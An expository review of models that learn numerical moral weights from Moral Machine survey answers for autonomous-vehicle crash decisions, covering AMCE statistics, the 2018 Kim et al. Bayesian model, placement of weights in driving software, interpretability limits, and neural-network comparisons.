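# Learned moral weights as readable parameters in autonomous vehicle decisions

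## Moral weights and how a driving system decides

An autonomous vehicle, which drives without a human, may occasionally face a crash in which every available path hurts someone. Researchers have proposed settling such cases with moral weights, which are numbers that set how much features such as youth, number of lives or law-breaking should count. The weights are estimated from people's answers to moral dilemmas. This approach is attractive because anyone can read a weight, object to it and change it. Most of the proposals exist as models or simulations, not as parts of a working car.

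*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical case in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly pedestrians crossing on a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers (a child and two adults).

To settle this with arithmetic, someone first has to list the moral dimensions, the abstract features of an outcome that people may count as morally relevant. They are abstract in the sense that many different people share them: a female doctor falls under both "female" and "doctor". Each dimension then gets a moral weight, the number that says how much it adds to or takes from the value of an outcome. A utility function turns all of this into one score. Here it is a weighted sum,

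u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x counts the survivors who have a given feature and each w is the weight on that feature. The weights below are invented, purely to show the mechanics.

| Moral dimension | Moral weight | Stay (passengers live) | Swerve (pedestrians live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | +1.0 | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Young | +0.6 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0 |
| Old | −0.3 | 0 | 3 × −0.3 = −0.9 |
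| Crossing illegally | −0.4 | 0 | 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 |
| Utility | | 3.6 | 0.9 |

With these numbers the car stays on course and the pedestrians die. Of the 2.7 gap between the scores, 0.6 comes from the child, 0.9 from the pedestrians' age and 1.2 from the red signal. Someone who thinks age should not count can set both age weights to zero. The scores then become 3.0 and 1.8, and the car still stays on course, but only because the pedestrians broke the law. Removing the red-signal weight too makes the outcomes tie, so something outside the formula has to decide.

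The formula also assumes that everything adds up, though this assumption is not one of the weights. Three people crossing illegally count exactly three times as much as one, and youth counts the same in a jaywalker as in a passenger. Kim and colleagues say they chose the linear form for simplicity. They estimated weights of this kind from people's answers on the Moral Machine website, which is also the source of their example.

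### The Moral Machine

In the Moral Machine, which opened in June 2016, people chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Their accepted manuscript puts the number of people at over 2.3 million.

A session has 13 scenarios, and in each one the car can either stay on course or swerve. The choice determines which of two groups, each with one to five characters, dies and which is spared. The site draws on twenty character types: man, woman, pregnant woman, baby in a stroller, boy, girl, elderly man, elderly woman, large man, large woman, male and female versions of an athlete, an executive and a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve scenarios test six moral dimensions, with two each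 for gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. The remaining scenario is entirely random. In every scenario the site also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the groups are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally or illegally. Together with the six dimensions, these make nine factors and about 26 million possible scenarios.

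The respondent knows for certain that everyone in the group that is not spared will die, and knows who is a child and who is a doctor. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed them to keep the project tractable.

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the chance that people spare a group when one feature of the group changes and the other features vary at random. Suppose people see 1,000 scenarios that set a young group against an elderly one, with everything else varied at random. They spare the young group 745 times and the elderly group 255 times. The AMCE for age is then 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, which is the value Awad and colleagues found. An AMCE of 0.49 means that people sided with the young about three times in four. It does not mean that 49% of people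 did so, or that a young life counts for 49% more.

The averaging can hide how much a preference depends on the situation. If people spare the young 85% of the time when the young are crossing legally and 64% of the time when they are not, the two differences are 0.70 and 0.28. When both situations are equally common, the AMCE is again 0.49. An AMCE therefore cannot simply serve as a moral weight in the table above, because it describes a difference in probability across a mix of scenarios, while a moral weight has to apply within a single scenario.

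The mix of scenarios also affects the size of the effects. In the main data, age scenarios always set younger people against older people, and gender scenarios always set women against men. Awad and colleagues note in the supplement that adding scenarios with similar groups on both sides, at equal weight, would roughly halve the effects for age, gender, fitness, status and species. The effect for number of lives would stay the same, so the ranking of the nine factors depends partly on the study's design.

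The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next strongest, in descending order, were for sparing lawful over unlawful pedestrians, higher over lower status, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest was a slight preference for staying on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, or roughly 53 choices to 47. Among single characters, people most strongly preferred to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog but above the cat, and a vehicle that faithfully copied these preferences would rank them the same way.

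Awad and colleagues then computed nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. A clustering procedure grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern. Respondents in the Southern cluster also have a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Only the preferences for sparing pedestrians and people who obey the law look about the same in all three clusters. Even so, people in poorer countries and in those with weaker legal institutions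 tended to be more tolerant of illegal crossing.

Differences between individuals looked smaller. About 493,000 respondents reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and splitting them by any of these traits reversed none of the nine preferences. But the respondents volunteered, and most were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as definitive evidence of what society wants. People also disagree about whether public preferences should set the weights at all.

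Researchers still use the nine-factor profile as a benchmark. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) computed the same nine AMCEs for 75 language model configurations and measured each profile's distance from the human one. Larger models tended to be closer, though a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%.

### Where a weight could act in a vehicle

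*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of stages. The system first uses sensors and maps to locate the vehicle. Perception detects and classifies the objects around the vehicle and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning generates a path for the vehicle, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

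Planning is the natural place for a moral weight, since the system chooses between alternatives there. A trajectory planner generates possible paths many times a second and picks the one with the lowest cost, calculated by a weighted formula called a cost function. A moral weight could be added to that formula as a term, with its sign flipped because lower cost is better.

The planner, though, has only estimates from the earlier stages to work with. Suppose the perception system estimates a 70% chance that a figure is a child, and a given path has a 10% chance of killing that person. The youth weight of 0.6 from the table then contributes 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.042. An ordinary term for comfort or progress along the route could easily outweigh that, depending on how the engineers scaled the rest of the formula. The control stage comes last and involves no further moral choice, but a car that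 skids off its planned path will not produce the outcome selected using the weights.

How often the weight would matter depends on how the designers use it. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) reserves the ethical choice for cases where every technical way out has failed and no legal constraint has settled the matter. Under that design, the weight would go unused on nearly every trip. If it were instead a term in the cost function, it would constantly affect how much room the car leaves a cyclist and how much it leaves an oncoming lorry. Awad and colleagues say that cases of possible harm are more common than cases of certain death, although their website tested only the latter.

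All of this assumes a separate planning stage, which some newer systems no longer have. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a shift towards end-to-end systems, in which a neural network learns to map sensor data directly to driving actions. Their main example is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, which replaced the whole chain from camera input to vehicle controls with a single network. Developers typically train such a network first to copy good human drivers, then refine it with rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother driving. A moral weight could be part of the reward, but engineers could not look it up in the finished network, and they would have to retrain the network to change it.

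In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the term "end-to-end" now covers very different designs, many of which keep structured intermediate representations. Some also evaluate several candidate trajectories before acting, and a readable weight could still be applied when the system scores those candidates.

Moral weights could also be placed in a separate validation layer. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces trajectories and an onboard validation layer that verifies them. Waymo (2026) defends this split by arguing that it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and its head of onboard software says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors'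 growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. But the comparison in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) supports a narrower claim, that engineers can trace a failure to a particular component more easily when the components are separate. Putting moral weights in a validation layer is hypothetical, and Waymo's layer is itself AI-based, so separating it from the driving model would not make it readable.

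### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Kim and colleagues promise "interpretable parameter values". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls interpretability a slippery concept, and "interpretable" can refer to three quite different claims about moral weights.

One is that a person can read the number. Weighted sums do well here. As *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) puts it, a linear model gives each feature a single weight whose size and sign directly show its contribution. This works only as long as the feature itself is clear, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that linear models built on heavily engineered features lose the advantage. The Moral Machine has a good example. Its scenario generator had a category of high "social value" that lumped pregnant women together with executives and doctors. A weight of 0.5 on that category would be easy to read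 and hard to interpret, because nobody could tell whether it reflected concern for the unborn or respect for money. (For the published analysis, Awad and colleagues narrowed the comparison to executives against homeless people.)

A readable weight does not necessarily affect the decision. In the table above, changing the weight changes the score by construction, but in a vehicle this needs to be tested by altering the weight and seeing whether the chosen path ever changes. The weight might have no effect because other terms are much larger, or because a legal constraint settles the case first. If an analyst fits a weighted sum to the behaviour of an end-to-end network, the resulting weights summarise what the network tends to do, and editing them would not change how the car drives.

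The most ambitious claim is that the number explains why people judge as they do. Kim and colleagues present their model both as a process a machine could follow and as a description of how the human mind handles moral dilemmas. Choices alone do not establish the second claim. Awad and colleagues note that respondents could weigh all nine factors or follow a simple rule such as "let the car always go onward". Suppose half of the respondents always spare the young and the other half ignore age, so that their choices split evenly. Together they spare the young 75% of the time, for an AMCE of 0.50. A population in which each person spares the young 75% of the time gives the same figure. Individual answers can separate those two populations, but they would not show whether a person who always spares the young is weighing youth very heavily or not weighing anything at all.

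An investigator can use a moral weight to explain why a car swerved, even if the weight doesn't reflect how people think, as long as it is readable and actually caused the decision. But someone who defends the weight by saying that it captures how the public thinks about such cases needs the psychology to be right.

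## The 2018 model that learns moral weights from Moral Machine answers

An AMCE summarises a whole population over a mix of scenarios. Kim and colleagues instead wanted a set of moral weights for each person that would predict how that person answers a new dilemma, and they wanted to learn those weights from very few answers. They argue that deep learning often needs millions of labelled examples and produces models that people struggle to interpret, while humans seem to learn moral values from a few noisy examples. So they based the structure of their model on a theory of how children learn morality.

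### From characters to a chance of swerving

The model represents each of the two outcomes as a list of 24 numbers describing who survives. Twenty count the survivors of each character type, and the other four describe circumstances, such as how many survivors were crossing on a red signal. If the car with failed brakes swerves and three elderly pedestrians live, the list might have 2 for "old man", 1 for "old woman" and 3 for "red light".

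Kim and colleagues then convert characters into moral dimensions. They multiply the list by a hand-made matrix of ones and zeros with 18 rows and 24 columns, where a 1 means that the character in that column has the feature in that row. A corner of such a matrix looks like this:

| | Girl | Man | Woman | Old man | Old woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Female | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
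| Young | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) lists all 18 dimensions: intervene, male, female, young, old, infancy, pregnancy, large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless, criminal, human, non-human, passenger, legal and illegal. Two old men and one old woman are coded as 3 for "human", 1 for "female", 0 for "young" and 3 for "old". "Intervene" is the only dimension that describes the action instead of the survivors. It is 1 if the car swerves and 0 if it stays on course, so its weight captures any general reluctance to swerve.

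The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum from the previous section. A sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, then converts the difference between the two utilities into the chance that a person chooses to swerve:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(u_stay − u_swerve))

Here is the brake-failure case again, with new invented weights: 1.0 for each person, 0.6 for young, −0.3 for old, −0.5 for crossing on red, 0.1 for being a passenger and zero for everything else. Staying on course saves a child and two adults in the car, so its utility is 3 × 1.0 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.9. Swerving saves three old people who were crossing on red, so its utility is 3 × 1.0 − 3 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.6. The difference is 3.3 in favour of staying, and the chance of swerving is 1 / (1 + e^3.3), or about 3.6%.

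Each weight in this formula has a fairly exact meaning. Adding one young person to a side multiplies the odds of sparing that side by e^0.6, about 1.8, in addition to any effect from the weight on human life. It is also easy to see which weights affect the answer. Removing either the red-signal weight or the two age weights raises the chance of swerving to about 14%, and removing all three raises it to about 43%. The weight on human life has no effect here because three people survive either way. For the same reason, the model could not learn from a person's answer to this dilemma how much that person values a human life.

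The 3.6% means that a survey respondent with these weights would choose to swerve in roughly one of 28 such cases. Presumably nobody wants a car that swerves at random in one crash out of 28, so a designer would have to replace the sigmoid with a rule such as "take the outcome with the higher utility". Under that rule, the car would always stay on course in this case.

### The theory of moral learning behind the model

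The theory comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. They ask how children learn to trade off the interests of different people, given that adults rarely state the principles they use. Their answer begins with a person whose utility includes other people's welfare:

U_i = (1 − γ_i) R_i + γ_i Σ_j α_ij R_j

R is the welfare each person receives, γ_i is how much person i cares about others as a whole, and α_ij is how much person i cares about person j in particular. Nobody could learn a separate α for every person they might meet, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues build α from weights on six kinds of relationship: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (people who have cooperated with you) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). The weight on self determines γ.

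Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.5 on self, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her in-group and 0.1 on all people (these numbers are also invented). Her brother falls under the last three, so his α is 0.5. A stranger from outside her group falls only under the last, so his α is 0.1. She would rather give one unit of welfare to her brother than four to the stranger, and she would be indifferent if the stranger got five. If she has a new cousin, an observer who knows her weights can predict how she will treat him.

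The observer has to infer those weights from behaviour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's weights and their group's typical weights together, using each estimate to refine the other. They tested it on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The simulated learner watched between 500 and 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own relatives and group. It quickly recovered the weights of those agents but remained quite unsure about the other group's.

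Kim and colleagues keep the theory's weighted utilities, probabilistic choice and hierarchy, but change much of the rest. In the theory, a weight applies to a relationship between the person deciding and the person affected. Moral Machine respondents are onlookers with no ties to anyone in the picture, so the 2018 model's weights apply to features of strangers. How much you owe your brother seems like a different question from how much a doctor's life is worth, so evidence that children learn about the first doesn't necessarily apply to the second. The theory also uses expected utility, which allows for uncertain outcomes, whereas the 2018 model treats every death as certain.

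The rest of the theory describes how people change their own weights. Learners move towards the weights of people they value, and also revise their weights when they come to care about someone to whom they had given no weight. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with his views about race. The 2018 model instead estimates weights from one session of answers and treats them as fixed.

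The theory's inventors present it tentatively. Their main results are simulations, they call specific choices such as the priors "at most provisional commitments", and they say their implementation is unlikely to be fully correct. They also mention that people may treat some values as impossible to trade for others, which no weighted sum can represent.

### How the model ties a person to a group

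The 13 answers from one session can't determine a person's 18 weights by themselves, so Kim and colleagues assume that each person's weights come from a normal distribution (a bell curve, here in 18 dimensions) centred on the weights of the person's group:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

The group could be a country, a culture or a region. The diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ_g measures how much members of the group disagree about each dimension, and the other entries measure how each pair of weights varies together.

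This pulls each person's estimated weights towards the group's. Suppose a group's average weight on youth is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between members. One member's few answers alone suggest a weight of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.6. If everything is roughly normal, the best combined estimate weights each number by the inverse of its variance and comes to about 0.78, much closer to the group's average than to 1.5. If the person had answered many more dilemmas, the estimate would be closer to their own answers.

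The covariances let the model use an answer about one dimension to estimate the weight on another. Kim and colleagues give the example of infancy and pregnancy, which they expect a culture to value together. If the correlation between the two weights is 0.8 and both vary equally, then learning that someone's weight on infancy is 0.5 above the group average raises the expected weight on pregnancy by 0.4, even if none of that person's scenarios included a pregnant woman. Kim and colleagues added these correlations, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had left out for simplicity.

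Estimation then follows Bayes' rule:

P(weights, group | answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights | group) × P(group)

The first term on the right is the product, over all answers, of the probability that the sigmoid gives to the choice the person made. The last term is the prior, which contains the assumptions about groups made before seeing any data. Kim and colleagues centre the group weights on zero and use the LKJ distribution, a standard prior over correlation matrices, for the covariances, with its parameter set to 2. With 18 dimensions, this gives each correlation a standard deviation of about 0.22 around zero, so the prior favours weak correlations between most dimensions.

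The LKJ distribution covers only correlations, and the paper gives no separate prior for how much people vary on each dimension. The same matrix Σ_g also appears in the prior for the group average. Taken literally, this means that a group whose members disagree a lot about a dimension is also more likely to have an extreme average on it, which is a strange assumption about moral norms.

The bell curve has drawn more criticism. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, suspects that Kim and colleagues chose their priors mainly for practicality, and questions whether people's values cluster around a group norm with few people far from it. Wiedeman and colleagues accept that a value which sums many small influences will tend towards a normal distribution, but point out that some moral values may combine other factors in a more complex way. The bell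 curve is an obviously poor fit for a divided society. If half of a country puts −1.0 on crossing illegally and the other half puts 0, the fitted curve centres on −0.5, a weight that nobody holds. With only a few answers per person, the model then pulls its estimate of each person's weight towards −0.5.

### What the tests measured

Kim and colleagues first fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents in Denmark. They plotted the group's weights, the covariance matrix and the individual weights of three people, which visibly differed. They didn't compare these estimates with anything else, so the plots illustrate the model but don't test it. The prior may account for much of what the covariance plot shows, because the matrix contains 153 separate correlations estimated from only 13 answers per person.

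The main test was prediction. From 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. They trained the model on each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. At the largest sample size, this means 1,024 answers for training and 640 to predict. They compared the full model with three simpler ones:

| Model | What the weights attach to | Separate weights for each person | Group average and covariances |
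|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters and circumstances | No | No |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract dimensions | No | No |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract dimensions | Yes | No |
| Full model | Abstract dimensions | Yes | Yes |

Benchmark 3 did not improve as the sample grew. One would expect this, because it models each respondent separately and learns nothing about one from another. The full model and the other two benchmarks improved with more respondents, and Kim and colleagues report gains from abstraction, individual weights and the group hierarchy.

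The paper shows the accuracies only as curves in a figure and gives no numbers for the gains. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) correctly predicted about 73% to 76% of held-out Moral Machine decisions with similar additive models. They used millions of decisions, all with pedestrians on both sides, so their results give a rough range for what is achievable, not an estimate of the 2018 model's accuracy.

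The comparisons also isolate the effect of each part of the model less cleanly than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark 2 and the full model to individual weights, but the full model also adds the group hierarchy and the covariances. Similarly, the gap between benchmark 3 and the full model combines the benefit of a shared average with the benefit of knowing which weights are correlated. Testing a version with the hierarchy but without the covariances would have shown whether the correlations help.

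For this test, Kim and colleagues assumed that all sampled respondents belonged to a single group. The results therefore support the idea that other people's answers help predict an individual's, but they don't show that the model can detect a country's norms, or that a Dane's answers are easier to predict from those of other Danes than from those of non-Danes.

Sivill partially replicates the work on different data. In a German virtual-reality study, 201 people went on a series of simulated drives and had to choose between two lanes with obstacles in both, such as a young boy, an old man or a kneeling man. Sivill adapted the 2018 model to these choices and predicted them with 82% accuracy. This suggests that the approach also works on data from outside the Moral Machine website. However, the study used six characters, which makes it simpler than the Moral Machine with its twenty, so the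 82% isn't comparable with results on the Moral Machine.

The last test concerned response times. If people take longer over close calls, a model that captures their preferences should predict which dilemmas will slow them down. Kim and colleagues took 22,451 judgments by 1,727 US respondents and discarded any that took more than 120 seconds, since people could walk away from the screen. They measured the certainty of each decision as the distance between the predicted chance of swerving and 0.5. In the worked example, a 3.6% chance of swerving gives a certainty of 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5. Without the age and red-signal weights, the chance is 43% and the certainty is only 0.07. On average, respondents took longer when the certainty was low.

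Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is a robust representation of how people resolve moral dilemmas. That seems too strong. The result suggests that the model distinguishes hard dilemmas from easy ones, which is useful, but many other mental processes would produce the same pattern. Someone who checks one rule after another ("spare humans", then "spare children", then "spare whoever obeys the law") would also be slow when the first rules don't settle the matter, without adding up any weights. Kim and colleagues also didn't test the three benchmarks on response times, so it's unclear whether a simpler model would have predicted them equally well.

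*A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, Kim's 2018 master's thesis at MIT, also uses response times to learn the weights quickly. A fast answer suggests a large difference in utility between the options, so it provides more information than the choice alone. A slow answer that looks out of character for the respondent might be a mistake.

### How far the weights can be read

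The arithmetic in this model is transparent. Whether a fitted weight means what its label suggests is less clear.

One problem is that the overall size of someone's weights reflects how predictably they answer as well as how strongly they care. In the worked example, doubling every weight would lower the chance of swerving from 3.6% to about 0.14%, and halving every weight would raise it to about 16%. Neither change would alter the ranking of the outcomes or the ratios between the weights.

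For example, suppose a respondent has exactly the weights in the example but clicks at random on a fifth of the scenarios. In the brake-failure case, this respondent swerves about 13% of the time (0.8 × 3.6% + 0.2 × 50%). To fit that rate, the difference in utility has to be 1.9 instead of 3.3. The fitted weights therefore shrink by about two fifths, and this person appears to care less about children, age and the law than an attentive respondent with the same morals. Random clicking is a realistic worry on a website that people visit for fun. Sivill asks whether respondents take the Moral Machine seriously and what happens if they get bored halfway through.

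The choice rule in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' theory, which underlies the model, multiplies the utilities by a separate parameter, β. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the better option. The theory also rescales the weights to be positive and sum to one, which stops them from absorbing changes in β. Kim and colleagues drop both β and the rescaling. Their weights can be negative, so the same rescaling would not work, but fixing the weight on a human life at 1 and expressing the others relative to it would have much the same effect. Without some step like this, a reader can safely compare two people's ratios of weights, but not the weights themselves.

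Another problem is that the dimensions overlap, so different weights can give the same totals. Every man in the Moral Machine is both "male" and "human", and every woman is both "female" and "human". If someone cares only about human life and values each man and each woman at 1.0, the weights could be 1.0 for human and 0 for each gender, or 0.8 for human and 0.2 for each gender. The few characters without a gender, such as the criminal, don't necessarily narrow down the weights, because they have dimensions of their own that can make up the difference. The choice of weights then depends on the prior. Considering only these three weights, a prior that pulls each of them towards zero equally would favour 0.67 for human and 0.33 for each gender.

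For anyone who wants to edit the weights, only the difference between the two gender weights is meaningful, not either weight alone. If "male" and "female" both have a weight of 0.33, the weights cancel whenever men and women are compared, so gender does not affect the decision. A regulator who set both to zero to remove gender would instead cut the value of each person by a third, from 1.0 to 0.67, and make everything else, including a red signal, count for relatively more.

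Individual weights are also very uncertain. With eight or 13 answers per person, many of a person's 18 weights will mostly reflect the group's average. The website's design adds to the uncertainty because each session includes only two scenarios built around any one factor, such as age. Sivill notes that Kim and colleagues discuss their results as point estimates, or single best values, and instead computes a full distribution for each group weight. A weight of 0.6 supports weaker conclusions if it could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.2 and 1.4 than if it lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

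Finally, respondents answered questions about pictures, but Kim and colleagues chose the 18 categories used to interpret their answers. If many respondents spared the doctor because they imagined the patients who would otherwise go untreated, the weight still appears under "doctor". If they cared about something that has no row in the matrix, its influence ends up in the closest rows. Sivill had to build a new matrix for the German data, with six dimensions, including "kneeling-down" and "self-preservation". None of the six is "young", so the young boy fits under "infancy", which the 2018 model keeps separate from "young". A label such as "infancy" can therefore refer to different things in two versions of what is supposedly the same model.

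Some simplification of this kind is unavoidable. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a machine with too little built-in structure learns slowly and generalises badly, while one with too much can't capture the variety of people's actual morals. The fixed list also doesn't let one feature change how much another matters, which Agrawal and colleagues found is needed to model people's answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that future models could learn the dimensions from data. That would reduce the influence of the researchers' choices, but the learned dimensions would have no names, and someone would have to decide what each one means before anybody could debate its weight.

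### What a vehicle would still need

Kim and colleagues built a model of survey answers, although the abstract of the published version calls it "a computational model for building moral autonomous vehicles". They did not connect it to a planner, simulator or car, and they tested it only on answers and response times from the Moral Machine. A working car would have to fill in the list of 24 numbers from uncertain sensor estimates, and it is hard to see how a camera could identify an executive or a criminal.

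A car using the model would also need a rule for whose weights to apply. The group average w_g estimates what is typical of a group, and using it as a decision rule can override the majority. Suppose three people's weights give utility differences of −0.5, −0.5 and +3.0 in favour of swerving. Averaging their weights gives about +0.67, so the car swerves, although two of the three would more likely have stayed on course. The scale of the weights partly reflects how consistently a person answers, so the third person may have outweighed the others just by answering more carefully. Kim and colleagues say that they leave aggregation out, and they point to the voting method of Noothigattu and colleagues as a natural complement to their work.

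## Weight models compared with opaque models

A neural network trained on Moral Machine choices can learn any combination of features that helps it predict them, while Kim and colleagues' model can only compute a weighted sum of fixed dimensions. How much better the network predicts than a weighted sum gives an idea of how much a short list of weights leaves out.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned this comparison into a method for improving readable models. They fitted a simple choice model and a neural network to the same data, then looked for the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most. They worked out which principle the simple model lacked, added it, and repeated the process.

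### Why the network replaces the data as the standard

Agrawal and colleagues used 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their starting model has 22 weights: one for each of the 20 characters, one for having to swerve to save a group, and one for the crossing signal. It turns totals into probabilities as the 2018 model does, but uses one set of weights for the whole population instead of separate weights for each respondent.

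The network receives the same information, encoded as 42 inputs, and has over 3,000 parameters. Any feature can change the effect of any other, and the network need not treat a girl on the left of the screen the same as a girl on the right.

Looking for places where the simple model disagrees with people's actual answers is an unreliable way to improve it, because the largest disagreements are often noise. In the worst one, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the humans. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4% is almost certainly a glitch, and changing the model to fit it would have made the model worse.

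The mathematics is short. Suppose each answer y is a true value f(x) plus noise with variance σ², and g(x) is the simple model's prediction. Then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

so the noise inflates every comparison with the data. Comparing g with the network instead removes σ² but brings in the network's own errors, which shrink as the dataset grows. This is only worthwhile with a lot of data. In an earlier version of the work, Agrawal and colleagues found that networks overtook the choice models only at around 100,000 decisions. With the small samples in the 2018 model's main test, a plain network would probably have done worse than the weights.

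### What 22 weights leave out

The biggest disagreements between the two models involved a human crossing illegally and a pet crossing legally. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues' earlier version, the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, with a cat in the other lane. People saved the woman 77.9% of the time, while the network predicted 79.7% and the choice model 41.1%. The choice model had learned penalties for illegal crossing and for swerving, which together outweighed the extra weight it gave a woman over a cat. People seemed to give humans priority over animals regardless of the crossing signal.

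The choice model made a similar error with age. When a man was in the car's path and a boy was in the other lane, people saved the man 11.3% of the time, while the model predicted 41.7%.

Agrawal and colleagues noticed that "humans versus animals" and "old versus young" were two of the six scenario types that the website's designers had built in, and added all six as principles. In the second round, they added finer contrasts, such as pregnant women against other humans. In the third and fourth rounds, they added combinations, such as a principle that applies only when the car is heading for humans crossing illegally and the alternative is to hit animals.

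| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Swerving and crossing signal only | 63.0% |
| 20 character weights only | 71.9% |
| All 22 weights | 75.6% |
| Plus six scenario types | 76.0% |
| Plus finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| Plus two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Plus three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The final readable model therefore matched the network. Neither could have done much better, because respondents disagree with each other. Even predicting the majority's answer to every dilemma gets only 80.4% of individual choices right, and that figure is somewhat inflated because the majorities were calculated from the same choices being predicted.

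On average, the original 22 weights lose only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, but the errors are concentrated in particular dilemmas. A car that used these weights and took the higher-scoring option would kill the pregnant woman to save the cat, a decision almost nobody would defend. Because a small average gap can include errors this serious, anyone approving a set of weights should look at the worst disagreements as well as the average.

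Finding the missing principles took human judgment. As an alternative, Agrawal and colleagues started with 1,562 features, including every two- and three-way combination of the original inputs, and repeatedly discarded those with no clear effect. The remaining 181 features gave an accuracy of 75.8%, slightly lower than adding six scenario types had given. The researchers say each scenario type is at least as complex as a 20-way interaction, so a search through pairs and triples would never find it.

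The website generated its dilemmas by type, so the method may have succeeded partly by rediscovering those types. Respondents never saw the type labels, but their answers still depended on the type, which suggests that people notice when two groups differ mainly in age. However, pedestrians in real traffic aren't sorted into contrasting groups, and it's unclear which of these principles would apply to an ordinary mixed crowd.

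### Testing the interactions on new respondents

The later rounds suggested three patterns that no plain weighted sum can produce. People favored humans over animals, but not when the humans were criminals. They seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was with them. When there was no crossing signal, they gave the benefit of the doubt to women and athletes in the car's path but not to men and large people.

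Patterns found by searching 15 million decisions may be accidental, so Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 paid respondents online and ran three tests, registering their predictions beforehand.

The result for criminals appeared in all 18 comparisons, but its size differed between the two groups. When the car was heading for an illegally crossing human and the alternative was a dog, Moral Machine users saved a criminal 37% of the time and an ordinary man 66%, compared with 63% and 81% for the paid respondents. A car following the majority of Moral Machine users would therefore kill the criminal, while one following the majority of paid respondents would kill the dog.

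The prediction about the benefit of the doubt also held in all eight comparisons. With a man in the car's path, a woman in the other lane and no signal, respondents saved the man 14% of the time, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal versions. When the man and woman switched places, respondents saved the man 55% of the time, compared with an average of 50%.

The evidence about children is much weaker than the reported significance suggests. Agrawal and colleagues report that three of four predicted differences were significant, and they explain the pattern by saying that children often don't know they are doing wrong. In the Moral Machine data, people choosing between a boy crossing illegally in the car's path and an old man saved the boy 64% of the time. When a man accompanied each of them, the boy's side was saved 52% of the time. The supplementary table for the new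 experiment lists 64% alone and 71% accompanied, a change in the opposite direction. The significance test would detect a difference in either direction. Either the table's column headings are swapped or the experiment contradicts the finding it was supposed to confirm.

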